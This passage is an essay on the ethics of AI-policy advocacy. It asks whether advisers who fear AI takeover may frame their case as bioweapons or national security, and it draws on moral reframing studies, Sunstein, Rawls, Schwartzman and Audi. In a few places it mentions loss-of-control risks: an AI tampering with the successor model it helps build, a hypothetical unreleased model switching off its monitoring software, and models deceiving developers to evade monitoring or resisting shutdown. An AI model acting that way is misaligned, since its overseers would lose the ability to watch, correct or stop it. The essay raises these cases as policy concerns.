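An adviser can put advice in the audience's terms whether she is laying out options or advocating one. As an honest broker, she could tell the Pentagon official that he might keep commercial models off sensitive networks, require independent tests, or rely on the companies' assurances, and explain what each would mean for military operations. As an issue advocate, she could explain why he should require independent tests. She would become a stealth advocate if she called herself a neutral technical expert and left out the options she disliked,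 even if she mentioned extinction.

Pielke's rule is mainly about what an expert wants, and only indirectly about why she wants it. An adviser who says "I'm here to ask for mandatory testing" has been open about her role, even if she gives only some of her reasons. This supports the defenders of recasting, but only if the testing rule is the outcome she wants. If she sees it as a step towards halting AI development, she hasn't disclosed her much larger aim.

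Many people in AI policy describe their job neutrally, as explaining AI to government. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke warns that experts who call themselves science communicators without thinking through their role are likely to end up as stealth advocates. He also thinks it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker on a heated issue, because everybody has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. A fellow who is a congressional office's only AI expert faces this difficulty. She could at least tell the office which options she favours and suggest someone who disagrees with her.

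### Does it persuade people?

Advisers also put things in their audience's terms because they expect it to persuade. The best-known experiments on this are by the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer, who study moral reframing, or arguing for a position by appealing to the values of people who would normally oppose it.

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, began by testing whether people put arguments in their audience's terms unprompted. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered those who wrote persuasive arguments a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. About a third attacked those values. They also asked conservatives to persuade liberals that English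 should be the country's official language, and 8% appealed to liberal values.

In four further experiments, each with about 260 to 300 participants, people read short articles and then rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale.

| Policy | Reframed argument | Comparison article | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health coverage is a right | 0.38 among conservatives |
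| High military spending | The military helps disadvantaged people gain equal standing (fairness) | The military unites the nation and keeps it strong | 0.52 among liberals |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | All citizens deserve equal treatment | 0.58 among conservatives |
| English as official language | It would spare immigrants discrimination (fairness) | A neutral history of neckties | 0.42 among liberals |

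These effects are sizeable for one short article, but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Obamacare effect runs from 0.03 to 0.72. The "conservatives" were also fairly moderate. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for a person one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, and the average participant leaned left. In the Obamacare experiment, that person would score about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate.

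In the same-sex marriage experiment, some participants read a neutral article about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic argument were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about skiing, so the argument won support rather than merely not annoying them. But liberals were 0.44 points less supportive after the patriotic argument than after the one about equality. That is unusual, since *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of the research, reports that a policy's existing supporters are mostly unaffected by how someone argues for it.

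Later studies, most of them about climate change and the environment, have been less encouraging. *Do environmental messages emphasising binding morals promote conservatives' pro-environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) tested messages about loyalty, authority and purity on 705 Americans. It found no evidence that any of the three narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did. A 2026 attempt to replicate *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a study of patriotic environmental appeals, also failed, according to FORRT's entry on the study in an atlas of replications.

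Two very large experiments had mixed results. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate activism among 31,324 Americans. One of the most effective, an appeal to keep the country's natural treasures pure and sacred, raised financial support for the cause by 6 percentage points compared with doing nothing, and by 7 points among Republicans. Financial support was measured by donations and promises to move money out of certain banks. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, but none increased donations. The results also differed little by party, which is some evidence against the theory that a message works by matching the audience's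 politics.

The advocate can also guess wrong about what the audience values. In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026) found that care and compassion was the top moral value of most liberals and most conservatives. Matching a climate message to a person's actual top value helped modestly, but assuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An adviser might therefore do better to ask a Republican senator what matters to them than to assume they care only about China.

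In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested arguments against two technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments about harm or unfairness persuaded people, but also made them see the issue more as one of right and wrong and less willing to compromise. Arguments about cost and inefficiency also persuaded people, but made them see the issue as less of a moral one. If the adviser expects her bill to go through months of bargaining, an argument about costs may serve her better than a stirring one about the nation.

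All of these participants were members of the public, reading short texts they couldn't question. Officials can ask what the adviser means, and many have staff to check what she says. More importantly, Feinberg and Willer changed the value they appealed to but not the subject; both military articles were about military spending. When the adviser talks to the Senate staffer about bioweapons instead of takeover, she changes which danger they are discussing. The experiments are closer to what she does at the Pentagon, where she still describes AI that disobeys people but explains why it matters to the armed forces.

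Even then, she should use only arguments she thinks are sound. Feinberg and Willer's 2019 review suggests that some people avoid reframing because it feels unethical to appeal to values they don't hold, or because they fear strengthening values they reject. They have a point. A liberal who told conservatives that uninsured people are disgusting, without believing it, would be giving a reason she doesn't accept, which is step 4 on the scale. The Pentagon adviser avoids this problem if she too wants the armed forces to have software they can rely on.

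### Sufficiency and fit, clause by clause

To judge whether her stated reason is good enough for the policy, the adviser needs the tests of sufficiency (would the reason be enough for her by itself?) and fit (does it support everything in the policy?). She can't judge this from the evidence on persuasion.

Suppose the bill she discusses with the Senate staffer has three clauses. The first requires companies to add misuse filters to their models that block requests for help making pathogens. The second requires firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The third restricts how companies may use AI internally to build their next models, for instance by requiring people to review any changes the AI makes to the training process. She has argued for the whole bill by citing the risk of bioweapons.

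That argument supports the first two clauses well, since they make instructions and materials harder to get. It gives little support to the third, because a terrorist can't question a model that only the company's researchers can use. Someone might steal the model or an employee might misuse it, but those are reasons to guard it and vet the staff. The adviser could say that automated research will produce models with dangerous knowledge of biology sooner, but the company could filter those models before releasing them.

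Loss of control is a much better reason for the third clause, because on that view the danger can arise before anything reaches the public. An AI system might tamper with the model it is helping to build, or the work might go faster than people can check it. Filters on what the public may ask would not prevent either problem.

To see how a bill can hide a bad fit, give each clause a cost and two benefits, in the same made-up units:

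| Clause | Cost | Benefit against bioweapons | Benefit against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| DNA-order screening | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| Limits on AI used to build its successor | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| Whole bill | 30 | 46 | 53 |

The adviser wants a clause if its two benefits together exceed its cost, so she wants all three. Her stated reason is sufficient only if the benefit against bioweapons exceeds the cost by itself. The whole bill passes this test, with a bioweapons benefit of 46 and a cost of 30, so she could truthfully say that she would support it for bioweapons alone. But the third clause fails, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 20. Someone who cared only about bioweapons would gain 16 from the full bill and 35 from a bill without that clause. The adviser therefore has to apply the tests to each clause, or the popular parts of the bill will help pass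 a clause that her argument doesn't support.

This matters when bargaining starts. Suppose an AI company offers to drop its opposition if the senator removes the third clause. The staffer has heard only about bioweapons, so she will probably recommend the deal, and given what she knows, she'd be right. The adviser can accept the loss of the clause, or explain the concern about loss of control and be asked why she didn't raise it earlier. She might also be tempted to invent a bioweapons argument for the clause, but then she would be giving a reason she doesn't believe rather than just leaving one out.

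She could have avoided this by giving the staffer a separate reason for the third clause at the first meeting. Without lecturing on extinction, she could have said, "This part is about companies losing track of what their own AI is doing." A staffer who found that far-fetched could then have said so before the senator put his name to the bill.

If a clause passes both tests, the adviser can truthfully tell anyone who later discovers her other reason that the policy never depended on it. She may still have left the staffer with a false idea of what she fears most, but the staffer hasn't supported a measure whose only real justification was hidden.

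### What else the audience may do with the argument

An argument that supports an adviser's policy can also support policies she opposes. Suppose she persuades a Pentagon official that AI is a contest with China, hoping he will back export controls on chips. He may back them but also conclude that American companies should build faster, keep their work secret and skip any test that causes delay. If her concern is that humans will lose control of AI, all three would increase that risk.

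The fullest version of this objection comes from the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He developed these ideas during an actual nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why competition with China should excuse AI companies from following them.

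Much of Khlaaf and West's criticism is about vocabulary. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers can put a number on "safe enough". The strictest level in one common scheme requires a safety system to fail no more than once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term to claim, for example, that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it has to be. They call this "safety revisionism". A military buyer may see the familiar term and assume that the usual checks have been done.

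They also argue that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so a lower standard for battlefield software could eventually affect hospitals or power plants. Companies keep their models' details secret and the armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can examine neither. They cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate these models, as an example of the trend. In their account, it tested what models could do instead of using traditional safety methods, and it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid" experimentation.

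Khlaaf and West object to arguments about existential risk, even openly made ones, because they consider such arguments speculative. They aren't accusing anyone of hiding a fear of extinction behind talk of security. They also tend to treat AI companies and AI safety groups as one party that wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, which describes a company selling to the Pentagon much better than someone who wants AI development to slow down. Their evidence that talk of extinction helped to weaken standards is thin. They quote Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and partly blame AI researchers for making "safety" sound detached from engineering, but Vance could have had plenty of other reasons for saying it.

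An advocate can contribute to an AI race without wanting one. Once officials accept that AI is a matter of national survival, the advocate has little say over how they respond.

Defenders of the security frame can reply that it needn't lead to a race. A military commander has good reason to want systems that obey orders, and a model that escapes control threatens the country that built it as well as its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses this reasoning to argue against a rush to superintelligence. Defenders can even cite Khlaaf and West, who argue that weak testing would leave American forces with unreliable software that adversaries could exploit. They make this national security argument for stricter safety standards openly, alongside their concerns about democracy and the laws of war.

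This reply works better for security than for competition. The Pentagon official can accept that an unreliable model is dangerous and conclude that he should wait for better tests. If the adviser has told him instead that the United States must stay ahead of China, he has a reason to count every delay as a loss, and she will have to argue against her own earlier case when she asks for a delay.

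## Can people support one AI policy for different reasons?

A Pentagon official who wants reliable software and an adviser who fears an AI takeover may back the same testing requirement. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), an article in the Harvard Law Review, that such agreements are an important source of social stability. If he is right, the official and the adviser don't need to share a reason. It is less clear whether they may hide their reasons from each other.

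### Agreeing on the result

Sunstein was writing mainly about judges. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a city may refuse a permit for a march. One values free speech because it helps people find the truth, another because it lets them govern themselves, and the third because it respects their dignity. Without settling that disagreement, they rule that the city must treat this march the same as a similar one it allowed last month. They agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it. Sunstein says that when a proposed reason divides people in this position, they move to a more specific one and offer no more theory than the case requires.

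One of his examples from outside the courts is the protection of endangered species, where people can support the same law for different reasons. Some think nature has value in itself, others worry about ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

Sunstein thinks this saves time, because judges have many cases to decide and limited capacity for philosophy. He also thinks it shows respect, because the court can rule against one side without telling it that its deepest convictions are false. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements play a large role in democratic discussion too.

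He doesn't claim that an agreement is right because people have reached it. A court can agree on something unjust, and a series of narrow rulings can contradict one another. Someone then has to argue from principle.

The philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" requires more agreement than Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement". In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic and an atheist who both believe in religious freedom have an overlapping consensus. If they agree only that a particular prisoner should get his prayer book back, they have an incompletely theorized agreement. The adviser and the Pentagon official are closer to the prayer book case, since they agree only on the test they want.

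### The proposal for AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They worried about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study what much more powerful systems might do. They proposed that the two groups set their dispute aside on particular policies if it looked unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent.

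They thought military AI was a promising subject because people from both groups had already campaigned on it together. They also suggested measures against AI-generated disinformation, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on technology that authorities could use to shape what people believe. On that last subject, both groups could support the same privacy rule, one because it worries about companies watching and nudging their customers, and the other because it worries that a single generation might use AI to fix its values in place for good.

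Stix and Maas drew on three episodes from the history of technology. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, and the field arguably lost a chance to influence policy. Biologists had done better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed missile defences, and their work contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

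These episodes are reasonable evidence that experts have more influence when they take a common position, but weaker evidence that people with different reasons can take one. The scientists who opposed missile defences shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they largely agreed on why the defences were dangerous as well as on what to do.

Stix and Maas also warned that partners who have never discussed their reasons may not know where they stop agreeing, and that the agreement may break down suddenly as AI changes. Partners who settle too quickly on one policy, they added, may end a discussion that would have led them to a better one. They may also have agreed only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore wanted such agreements to stay close to concrete measures.

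They hoped that policymakers would see a single community of experts instead of rival interest groups. But a senator who hears that two groups of experts jointly support a bill may assume that they agree about the dangers. The groups can avoid misleading her by saying that they agree on the bill but disagree about much else.

### Partners who care about the reason

Later writers have been less hopeful. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) thought a truce was possible in a few areas, such as algorithm audits and bans on military AI, but called the possibility "perhaps slim". The main obstacle is distrust, and for some critics a partner's reasons can be enough to rule out an alliance. The linguist Emily Bender had said that people who warn about existential risk were "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harms. The computer scientist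 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had linked the fear of extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds the familiar complaint that work on speculative dangers diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming.

Sætra and Danaher suggested discussing the disagreement openly by placing every risk on a chart of likelihood and severity. Extinction might appear as unlikely but extremely severe, and biased algorithms as almost certain but less severe. People who disagreed about the chart could still work together to pass a law that addressed both risks. Sætra and Danaher doubted that the harshest critics would help make the chart.

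Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how often the two fields engage with each other. They collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and used a language model to classify how each paper treated the other field. About 95% showed little or no engagement. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence: placing both sets of concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict | 72 |
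| Critical bridging: working on a shared problem while spelling out the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other side | 32 |

Compartmentalized coexistence is the closest of the three to what Stix and Maas proposed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think it can help people with deep differences build a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators. But they warn that it also lets people use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities. Research papers are only a rough guide to lobbying, where people have more to gain from such cover.

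### Which incidents count?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields could cooperate more on incident reporting. Suppose that parents' groups, national security hawks and people who fear extinction all support a bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. The parents want somebody to notice when chatbots harm children. The hawks want to know when foreign spies get hold of American models. People who fear extinction want early signs that companies are losing control of their systems. The bill passes without defining a serious incident, so the regulator has to decide which incidents count as serious.

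| Incident | Parents' groups | Security hawks | People who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a boy of 14 to harm himself | Essential | Not needed | Low priority |
| Foreign hackers copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| An unreleased model switches off the software monitoring it, and staff notice within an hour | Not needed | Useful | Essential |

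They also disagree about who should see the reports. Parents want them published, while hawks want them kept secret because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Safety researchers want data they can study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers to provide that data.

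The regulator could demand reports on all three kinds of incident, but it would still have to choose which ones to investigate. Suppose it receives 5,000 reports a year about chatbots and children and 20 about models evading their monitors, and can investigate one report in 20. If it chooses at random, it will investigate about 250 reports about children and about one about monitors. The people who fear extinction would get the law they supported, but the regulator would skip about 19 of the 20 incidents they most wanted it to examine.

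If the regulator investigated all 20 instead, it could still look into 231 of the reports about children. The parents might well accept that, but somebody has to ask them, and it's hard to do that without explaining why the regulator should investigate a model that hurt nobody before a report that a child was hurt.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They must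 report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The law would not ordinarily cover a chatbot that encouraged one boy to harm himself.

Florida started with harms like the boy's. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on an "AI Harms Reporting Form" for dangerous companion apps. People could use such a form to report what the chatbot told the boy, but it would be poorly suited to reporting an unreleased model that had switched off its monitor.

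The supporters of incident reporting have so far agreed only on a phrase, so they start to disagree when they become more specific, whereas the judges Sunstein describes get past disagreements that way. The supporters' agreement is vaguer than it sounds, which Stix and Maas warned could happen.

### Does the theory excuse silence?

Sunstein's theory offers some support to people who recast their concerns, because it doesn't require partners to agree on their reasons or, arguably, even to raise them. Nobody accuses a judge of deceit for leaving her philosophy of free speech out of a ruling. A mother who comes to a meeting to talk about what a chatbot said to her son probably doesn't want to debate human extinction first, and an ally who doesn't raise the subject may be showing consideration.

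Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements of incompletely theorized agreements. Around the time it was adopted, the philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about people with violently opposed ideologies who said they agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

But the people in Maritain's story all knew that the others had different reasons, and they were content not to argue about them. The staffer who heard only about bioweapons doesn't know there is a disagreement, so she hasn't chosen to set it aside.

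Sunstein's judges also believe the narrow reason they give. An advocate who supports a child safety bill only as a precedent for limits on AI development agrees with the parents on the result but doesn't share even a narrow reason for it. Sunstein's theory gives more support to an advocate who passes the test of sufficiency, because she shares the parents' reason, even though she also has another.

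Allies in a policy campaign have a stronger claim to know each other's reasons when those reasons will affect what one of them does later. A parents' group has no claim to hear about an ally's religion, for instance. But before lending its name to the campaign, it would want to know of any reasons that will affect which clauses she gives up in a negotiation, or whether she leaves once the policy has set the precedent she wants.

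A partner's claim to be told a reason is stronger still if knowing it would have kept her from joining. An organiser who hid a fear of extinction from a critic like Bender might gain a signature she would otherwise have withheld. Telling her would let her decide only whether to join. He could still believe whatever he liked, so she would not have a veto over his private beliefs, as he might object.

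People in AI safety may also face more suspicion than most. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer, says outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, which tend to lead to "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". A partner who later discovers an unstated reason may not believe it was left out to save time.

### Openly mixed coalitions

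The Future of Life Institute has organised two coalitions whose members' differences were fairly easy to see. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute counts more than 134,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A short introduction lists the concerns behind the statement, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and human extinction. Bannon and Rice didn't have to agree on which of these mattered most, but both could see that extinction was among them.

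In March 2026, the institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes it as 34 principles under five themes. One principle would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe, and another would stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots. The published supporters include Parents RISE!, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, along with PauseAI and ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. John Sherman, who recommended taking "side roads" to existential risk, also signed.

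The declaration is less direct about extinction than the 2025 statement. The agenda for the drafting meeting, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), openly credits the declaration's preamble to the institute. The preamble mentions threats to national security, prosperity, liberty, democracy, childhood and faith, but not to human survival. However, the principles forbid AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down, so a parent who read them would have realised that some of her allies were worried about more than chatbots.

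About 90 people attended the meeting in New Orleans in January. According to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a report in The Verge, they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The organisers could have been more open about the guest list, but the guests had met each other weeks before the declaration came out.

One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said in a note published with its endorsement that the provisions on legal liability and competition needed more work. Its partners therefore know where it may stop agreeing with them. Stix and Maas feared that partners would often not know this about each other.

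The declaration doesn't say which principles its supporters would give up first. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, which also signed, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's power unless it allied with constituencies that have their own power. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Anton Leicht fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. If Congress offered to pass the child protection principles without the ban on superintelligence, the parents might accept and PauseAI might refuse. The parents would be disappointed, but they could hardly say PauseAI had misled them about its aims.

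## Must people in public life believe the reasons they give?

The members of a coalition can decide among themselves how much to say about their reasons, but the people who have to obey the resulting law take no part in that decision. If Congress requires AI companies to test their models before release, engineers, investors and customers have to live with the delay whether or not they agree with the requirement. Many political philosophers think lawmakers owe these people a justification, but they disagree about whether lawmakers have to believe the justification they give and whether it has to be what motivated them.

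### Reasons that other citizens could accept

*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), by the American philosopher John Rawls, gives the best-known account of what such a justification must be like. Rawls assumed that free people will always hold different religions and philosophies, which he called comprehensive doctrines. He therefore argued that when they settle fundamental political questions, they should give one another reasons that people with other doctrines could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this public reason. Rawls remarked that Servetus, whom Calvin's Geneva executed for heresy, could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, so a reason can be intelligible to someone and still fail this test.

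Public reasons appeal to political values, such as justice, the common defence and the general welfare, which are all in the preamble to the US Constitution. Secular reasons don't automatically qualify. Rawls treats an argument that depends on a philosophical theory of the good life the same way as an argument from scripture.

Under his test of legitimacy, we use political power properly only when we "sincerely believe" that the reasons we would offer for it are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. A minister who closes a sect's meeting hall as a fire hazard while believing the building is safe fails this test, even though fire safety is an acceptable public reason.

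Rawls allowed people to bring their comprehensive doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also give public reasons sufficient to support the policy. He called this condition the proviso. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met it, despite their religious language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He left open whether the public reasons must come on the same day or later, and who must give them.

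Rawls also described two ways of talking that can support public reasoning but aren't part of it. In declaration, people explain their own doctrine, without expecting others to share it, and show how it leads them to endorse shared political values. In conjecture, a speaker argues from what she believes is someone else's doctrine. Rawls said conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative", so she has to explain what she is doing and say that she doesn't hold the premises herself.

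Suppose the adviser is an atheist who wants a pastor to support limits on AI that improves itself. She could use conjecture and say, "I don't share your faith, but if God made people responsible for the earth, I think you have a reason not to hand that responsibility to machines." If she quoted Genesis and let him think she was a believer, she would be giving a reason she doesn't believe, which is step 4 on the five-step scale. She didn't need to disclaim any premise at the Pentagon, because she too wanted the armed forces to have reliable software.

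### What insincerity does to an argument

One objection to public reason is that it encourages hypocrisy, because people learn which reasons are acceptable and recite them. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman replied in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2010) that public justifications have to be sincere as well as public. In an earlier essay, *Judicial Sincerity*, he had distinguished sincerity from candour, a more demanding duty. A judge is sincere if she believes what she says in her opinion, even if she doesn't publish everything she thought.

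Schwartzman's main argument is that giving reasons in public improves political decisions because other people can find mistakes in those reasons. Suppose the adviser argues for a testing law on the basis of bioweapons, and a biologist shows the staffer that the tests would miss most of the danger. If bioweapons were the adviser's real reason, she would change the tests or drop the law. If she was only using the argument, she will switch to cyberattacks and ask for the same law. The biologist's correction will not have improved the proposal, and nobody will have examined the adviser's real argument, about AI takeover, which may also contain a mistake.

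Insincerity also affects people who had no part in it. Once listeners expect speakers to choose reasons strategically, they start to discount all the reasons they hear, including honest ones. A biologist who is worried about pathogens then has trouble being taken seriously, because earlier speakers raised the same concern to advance other goals.

The damage extends to accountability. Suppose Congress passes the adviser's three-clause bill in order to prevent bioweapons attacks. Five years later, a reviewing committee asks whether the limits on using AI to build its successors have made such attacks less likely. They haven't, so it recommends repeal. It never asks whether the limits have helped people keep control of AI, because nobody told Congress that this was their purpose.

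### Does the reason have to be the real motive?

In *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), the philosopher Robert Audi asks people to do more than believe the reasons they give. He proposes two principles for people who advocate laws that restrict conduct. Under the principle of secular rationale, they should have, and be willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for the law. Under the principle of secular motivation, they should also be motivated enough by such a reason to act on it even if their other reasons disappeared.

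Audi imagines a group that, for religious reasons, wants the law to require circumcision. It could cite statistics on cervical cancer among the wives of uncircumcised men. If the group doesn't find those statistics convincing, Audi says, it is using them to "cloak" its religious motive. He recommends that people list their significant reasons, consider how much each motivates them by itself, and ask what they would do without the others. He accepts that they can do this conscientiously and still be wrong about their motives, and suggests that people who disagree with them can help by asking awkward questions.

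Audi's second principle closely resembles the test of sufficiency, but it doesn't strictly apply to the adviser. A fear of AI takeover is a secular reason, and Audi says that people with no religious reasons needn't examine their motives. He singled out religion for particular reasons, such as the danger that one faith will dominate others and the difficulty of compromising over what people take to be God's will. Extending his principle to AI is therefore an analogy, based on his more general worry about people who win support with arguments that don't motivate them.

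Schwartzman rejects any strict requirement about motives. He also rejects a weaker standard, private sincerity, which drops the demand that public statements be sincere. One way to understand private sincerity is that a person needs a good public reason in her own mind, whatever she says aloud. The three standards give different verdicts on two advisers who both argue from bioweapons and both fear takeover more:

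| Standard | Adviser who thinks bioweapons justify the law | Adviser who thinks they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Private sincerity | Passes | Passes, if fear of takeover is a good public reason |
| Public sincerity (Schwartzman) | Passes | Fails |
| Motivation (Audi, extended to AI) | Passes only if bioweapons alone would have moved her to advocate the law | Fails |

The first adviser may well fail the third standard. She could think bioweapons are reason enough for Congress to pass the law and still admit that she would never have spent a year in Washington on it if she hadn't been afraid of takeover.

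Critics of Audi's view argue that an advocate's motive has no bearing on whether a law is justified. If screening DNA orders prevents a pandemic, it does so whatever her motive. Under Audi's principle, she should stop advocating a law she correctly believes to be good. People are also poor judges of their own motives, and requiring them to have the right motive would tempt them to invent one, which would produce more insincerity.

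Michael Neblo offers a counterexample in *Motive Matters*. Someone opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and would otherwise oppose it less or not at all. He can give the same respectable arguments as any other opponent. Neblo thinks we would still refuse to call him a reasonable person using public reason, because reasonable people are actually motivated by the good reasons they give for disagreeing.

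Neblo's example shows that a motive can discredit a speaker, but the motive in that example would be wrong to act on even openly, unlike wanting humanity to survive. The adviser's motive is more likely to cause trouble by distorting her judgement. Since she wants the law anyway, she may sincerely find weak evidence about pathogens more convincing than she should. Rawls's remedy for hidden influences of this kind was to examine the argument. He wrote that political values must not be "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes by comprehensive doctrines", but he judged distortion only by whether the resulting order of priorities was itself unreasonable.

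That makes Schwartzman's standard the most defensible of the three. It rules out the adviser who uses an argument she thinks is bad and allows the one who thinks her argument is good, though listeners may still not learn what moves her.

### Different reasons for different people

Rawls and his followers mostly think citizens should justify laws to one another with shared reasons. Others defend convergence, in which a law can be legitimate because each person has their own sufficient reason to accept it, even if no reason is common to all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* associates this view especially with Gerald Gaus. Convergence resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, but it is a theory of what makes a law legitimate, whereas Sunstein was mostly explaining how people manage to agree.

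In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Paul Billingham gives the example of a law that provides an income for the long-term unemployed. A libertarian might support it because, without it, private property would leave some people worse off than if nobody owned anything. A follower of Rawls might support it because it helps the worst off, and a Christian because the Bible commands people to help the poor. Each can accept the law for a different reason and recognise that the others have reasons of their own.

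The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that this is insincere. He thinks people should support a proposal only if they reasonably believe that the other person is justified in accepting both the proposal and the arguments they have offered for it. The libertarian thinks the Christian's reason is false, so how can he tell her that it justifies the law? Enrico Zoffoli's *The Role of Public Reason's Principle of Sincerity* quotes a similar question from Audi: if the reason is adequate, why doesn't it move the person who offers it?

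Billingham replies that a person can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified in thinking that the sun went round the earth, given what he knew. Someone who rejects the authority of the Torah can still see that a Jewish friend has a reason not to eat pork. Zoffoli goes further, arguing that sincerity is desirable but shouldn't be a strict requirement. A sincerity requirement depends on what people actually believe, and many people reason badly. If their beliefs determine what counts as a justification, he argues, we give up on finding good reasons, which was the purpose of public justification.

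Convergence has limits. Billingham says it is manipulative to rely on another person's belief when you know it rests on false information. A modern Aristotle who thought the sun went round the earth could easily learn otherwise, so nobody may justify a law to him on the basis of that belief. Similarly, an adviser manipulates a senator if she uses his belief that a Chinese laboratory has already built superintelligence to win his vote for chip controls, even though she knows the belief is false. But she does nothing wrong by appealing to a senator who cares more than she does about American leadership, as long as the controls would serve it and she doesn't pretend to share his enthusiasm.

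Convergence also does less to justify an adviser's silence about her own reasons than it first seems to. Billingham holds that citizens may appeal to any reason they think relevant, including religious ones. An adviser who accepts this can defend her allies' right to their own reasons, but the view gives her no principle for withholding hers.

### Is fear of extinction a public reason?

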